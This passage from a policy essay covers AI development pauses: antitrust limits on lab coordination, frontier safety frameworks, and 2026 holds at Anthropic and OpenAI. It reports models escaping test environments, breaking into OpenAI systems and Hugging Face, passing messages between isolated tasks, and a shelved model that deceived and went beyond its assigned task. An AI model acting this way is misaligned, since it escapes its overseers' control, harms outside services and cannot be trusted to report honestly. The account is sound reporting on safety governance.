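4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
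5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their proposal does not specify how dangerous a capability must be or when two models count as similar, so a lab could argue that any given failure did not concern it.

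They also foresee ways a pause could go wrong. A leading lab might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Labs might also keep improving their methods on small models and then leap ahead when the pause ended, so the restrictions would have to slow research on new abilities as well as releases. The 2020 moratoria did not restrict research. Microsoft improved its face software while refusing to sell it to police, which would matter a great deal if the danger lay in the software's abilities rather than in who used it.

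Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses how far each would expose the labs to American antitrust law.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Little, because the labs agree on nothing |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract, with penalties for breaking it | High; courts might condemn it without hearing a defence |
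| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses | Lower, but one lab's failed test still limits another's output |
| Legal requirement | The law makes labs test their models and pause | Largely disappears |

### Why the labs cannot simply agree

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Labs that agreed to stop developing and releasing models would, in form, be limiting their output.

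A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case about an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

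To trust a pause, labs would want a firm commitment, notice of failed tests, proof that the others had stopped and a penalty for cheating. These features would also make the pause legally dangerous, because each would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could instead make separate commitments without discussing them with one another. As far as the public record shows, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did much the same in 2020, each announcing its own decision. Antitrust law does not stop a company from following a rival's public example. If the three had agreed in advance to refuse to supply the police, the agreement could have looked like a boycott organised by competitors, which the law also restricts.

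Because the three companies announced their moratoria separately, their commitments were imprecise. Each set its own terms, no outsider could check compliance, and each could decide later what its words meant, as IBM did over its British contract. Loose promises were tolerable when the worst result was a police force buying a face search from someone else. AI labs that feared losing their lead would have much more reason to suspect each other. Felstead concludes that a lab pausing alone would accomplish little, and Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

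The US government has so far given the labs little guidance. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies offered no replacement. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, and the institute responded by asking for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety.

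That April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned companies against "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A lab can ask the agencies to review a plan in advance, but Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the review often takes months. Felstead would not give the labs a general exemption, since the industry is already concentrated and a safety agreement could be used to hide ordinary collusion.

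The simplest legal solution is a law requiring labs to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In 2018, Brad Smith asked Congress for a law binding every supplier of facial recognition. Felstead saw no sign in June 2026 that Congress was about to pass such a law for frontier models.

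## Frontier developers' promises to pause and the models held back in 2026

Congress has passed no law that would make a frontier developer stop when one of its models turns out to be dangerous. The leading developers have instead written their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company means to have ready before a model gains them. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company says it will hold the model back or stop working on it. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all made this promise depend on what their rivals do as well.

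### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the same month that Alaga and Schuett proposed coordinated pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. This went further than any public promise IBM, Amazon or Microsoft made in 2020, because it covered development of the product.

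Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, and that a company that stopped alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Brad Smith made the same argument about facial recognition in 2018, and Anthropic uses his phrase, "race to the bottom".

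Anthropic now lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, Anthropic would look for an increase of about 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one. In July it added that the doubling test is not met if AI tools only offset other slowdowns and keep progress at its usual speed, even if progress would be far slower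 without them.

An appendix sets out when the promises to delay apply.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and all of them can show strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
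| Competitors have one or soon will, and at least one of them can't show strong safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is an inference from the first two, since Anthropic lists no commitment for that case, which is the one it says it is preparing for. A single careless rival would release Anthropic from its promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In the first row's case, if Anthropic believed it was four months ahead, it could delay for about four months before the promise lapsed, whether or not it had contained the risk.

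In Katja Grace's model, a developer facing a moderately high chance of disaster should hold off as long as the others do. The second row comes closest to this behaviour. It is difficult to sustain because each developer has to be able to see that the others are holding off.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them conclude that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the policy answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably.

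Anthropic was more open than IBM had been about its 2020 letter. It announced the change, gave its reasons and keeps a public log of every revision. But it withdrew the promise before the promise had required any sacrifice, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept it.

### The conditions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Only the Critical level can therefore hold up training. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

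In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The duty to announce is the most useful of the four conditions, because without it outsiders could not tell whether a company had loosened its rules.

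Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and updated it in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the company's reviews before it launches a model with a dangerous ability. The company also reviews large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google had written in the previous version, from February 2025, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators.

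These clauses weaken the frontier developers' pauses when others go ahead. Microsoft's 2020 halt, by contrast, continues until Congress passes a law, so inaction by Congress prolongs it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, weeks after rewriting its policy, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because it was much better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models. At the launch, the company showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws in software without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

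The restriction does not seem to have come from a pause clause. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not for hacking. Anthropic went beyond its written rules, which counts in its favour, but customers and rivals could not have predicted the decision from those rules.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but kept using it internally. In a July post, the company described how its researchers had used the model to discover two new attacks on cryptographic methods. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The company also kept building more capable models. On 9 June it began selling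 Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

The public therefore waited about two months. Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of the sales it lost, but any loss would have come at an awkward time, because both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic could keep selling its older models in the meantime, and the publicity about a model too dangerous to sell may have helped the company.

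This kind of release hold makes sense when the danger is what customers might do with the model. A few weeks' head start lets defenders repair their software before attackers get the same tool. But the hold doesn't address what the model might do inside the company, which became the problem at OpenAI that summer.

The US government also imposed a hold. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order restricted who could use finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

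### Requests for a brake

On 4 June 2026, a little over three months after giving up its own promise to pause, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to pause AI development. It did so in *When AI builds itself*, an essay co-written by Jack Clark, by then its head of policy. The essay uses public benchmarks and unpublished company data to show that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It says this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

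Anthropic's request was milder than some headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, ran under a headline that said the company was urging a global pause. In the key sentence, which Scientific American quotes, Anthropic favours giving the world an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, so that alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) and social institutions can keep up.

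For that option to exist, Anthropic wants several leading labs to take part, with oversight that everyone trusts and agreed rules for starting and ending a slowdown. It warned that a pause by one company would have little effect if other well-funded labs kept racing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, and planned to brief lawmakers in the following months. In 2020 Clark had asked of people who restrain themselves, "but what about them?" That question was still unanswered six years later, and Anthropic was asking governments and rivals to help answer it.

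The sequence looked bad because Anthropic had just decided it could not bind itself, yet was telling everyone that developers might need to be bound. The two positions are consistent if one company halting alone achieves little. They would be more convincing if Anthropic had kept some demanding promise that did not depend on its rivals, such as a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it to train the next.

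The labs' employees made a similar request on 28 July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and Willison (2026) soon counted 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

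The signatories started from the labs' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, and to support an international framework for doing so. The 2023 letter had asked the labs to halt immediately for six months. The new request came from people inside the labs and did not call for an immediate halt.

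The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections raised within two days of the statement. Critics called it virtue signalling and naive about China, and they suspected regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that suit themselves. They also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

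Suspicion about motives is reasonable. A slowdown that froze every company in its current place would protect the leaders, two of which were about to sell shares. But it would also reduce the growth that the share sales were meant to fund, so the leaders had commercial reasons both for and against it. The signatories did ask for an international arrangement, but asking the American government for one is not evidence that the Chinese government would agree.

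The objection that labs could stop themselves is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI was doing so in the same weeks. But a lab can stop only its own work and cannot inspect a competitor's data centre. Felstead's analysis of antitrust law suggests that labs would also take a serious legal risk by agreeing among themselves to stop. The national law that Microsoft set as its condition for selling facial recognition to US police has still not passed after more than six years, which is a reason for labs not to wait for a law before acting cautiously.

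The statement has so far drawn more support than concrete action. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it a week later and called for mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In October, OpenAI favoured combining collective action by the labs with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and said that those on pacing would follow "soon".

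### OpenAI stops part of its training

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards deliberately reduced to show what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. They also broke into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

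A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July break-ins. Under the framework, a Critical finding required safeguards during development as well as at release, so it could delay training.

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The halts covered different parts of its work and ended in different ways.

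| What stopped | What it took to resume |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access | New controls; staff cleared each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, while OpenAI tested its research environments and expanded monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, pending smaller runs and more evidence of good behaviour |
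| Many training and testing jobs involving Astra | Still on hold on 18 August, until staff moved them to more secure systems |

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model already trained on large amounts of text practises tasks, and a scoring system rewards it for succeeding. This stage produces much of the skill that lets models work on their own. Halting it therefore means halting work to make models more capable. No company clearly halted such work on facial recognition in 2020.

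OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much it cost. The only figure it gave was for the overhead of its new monitoring, roughly 20% of the computing used by the monitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats this as a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which would be true only if OpenAI monitored nearly everything running on it. If monitored work took up 30% of a cluster, the overhead would be 6% of the total.

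OpenAI's own account suggests that it had good reason to stop. It says its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every training run that used tools. Under the new system, if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

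Whether this was a training pause depends on how much training has to stop. OpenAI halted one stage of training on some models for two weeks and delayed its biggest run for longer, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the halt and 27 days after the first warning. At first, only trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities.

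It was nonetheless a real halt to part of the training of frontier models, though OpenAI acted alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. That is consistent with the Mythos case, in which Anthropic restricted a finished model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported that their own models had got out of test environments, but neither company seems to have announced a halt to training in response. By contrast, IBM's rivals followed its lead within three days in June 2020.

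Pachocki wanted to go further. In early September, just after his company released what its admirers called a generational leap, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

OpenAI continued to strengthen its test environments through the autumn. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved training and testing into an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack it. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI then discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences. By that point the halt looked more like an engineering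 repair than an open question about whether to continue, though a lab in a hurry could have skipped the repair.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that it was to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model.

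Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model the company shelved "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. The problem was therefore with its ability to work independently, which was supposed to be its selling point. An assistant that works alone for hours is more useful than one that keeps asking questions, but only if it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on what it did.

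The hold stopped one release. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and two other models from September and kept working on a successor. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, which is a lesson of the July break-ins. The direct loss to OpenAI seems to have been a delay of some weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

The public learned about this hold from the Journal. Without that report, OpenAI could have skipped from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 with little explanation, and there may be earlier such cases at several companies. Maas made the same point about abandoned technologies in general, which leave few traces.

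Holding a model back from customers can also leave the danger inside the company. The July break-ins happened during OpenAI's internal tests, before any customer was involved. In its policy, Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by AI systems to arise first inside the big AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. It plans to respond by publishing reports on its systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall danger, rather than by halting development.

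OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. If OpenAI applied this strictly to itself, it would have to justify continuing each run, whereas under its framework only a Critical finding requires safeguards during development.

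OpenAI named aviation and nuclear power as industries to emulate. Nobody involved in the 2026 holds seems to have cited the facial recognition moratoria. Anthropic justified its rewritten policy with a general argument about competition, and OpenAI justified its pause with its own incident and tests. Clark, who had written about both subjects, is the only clear link between the two episodes.
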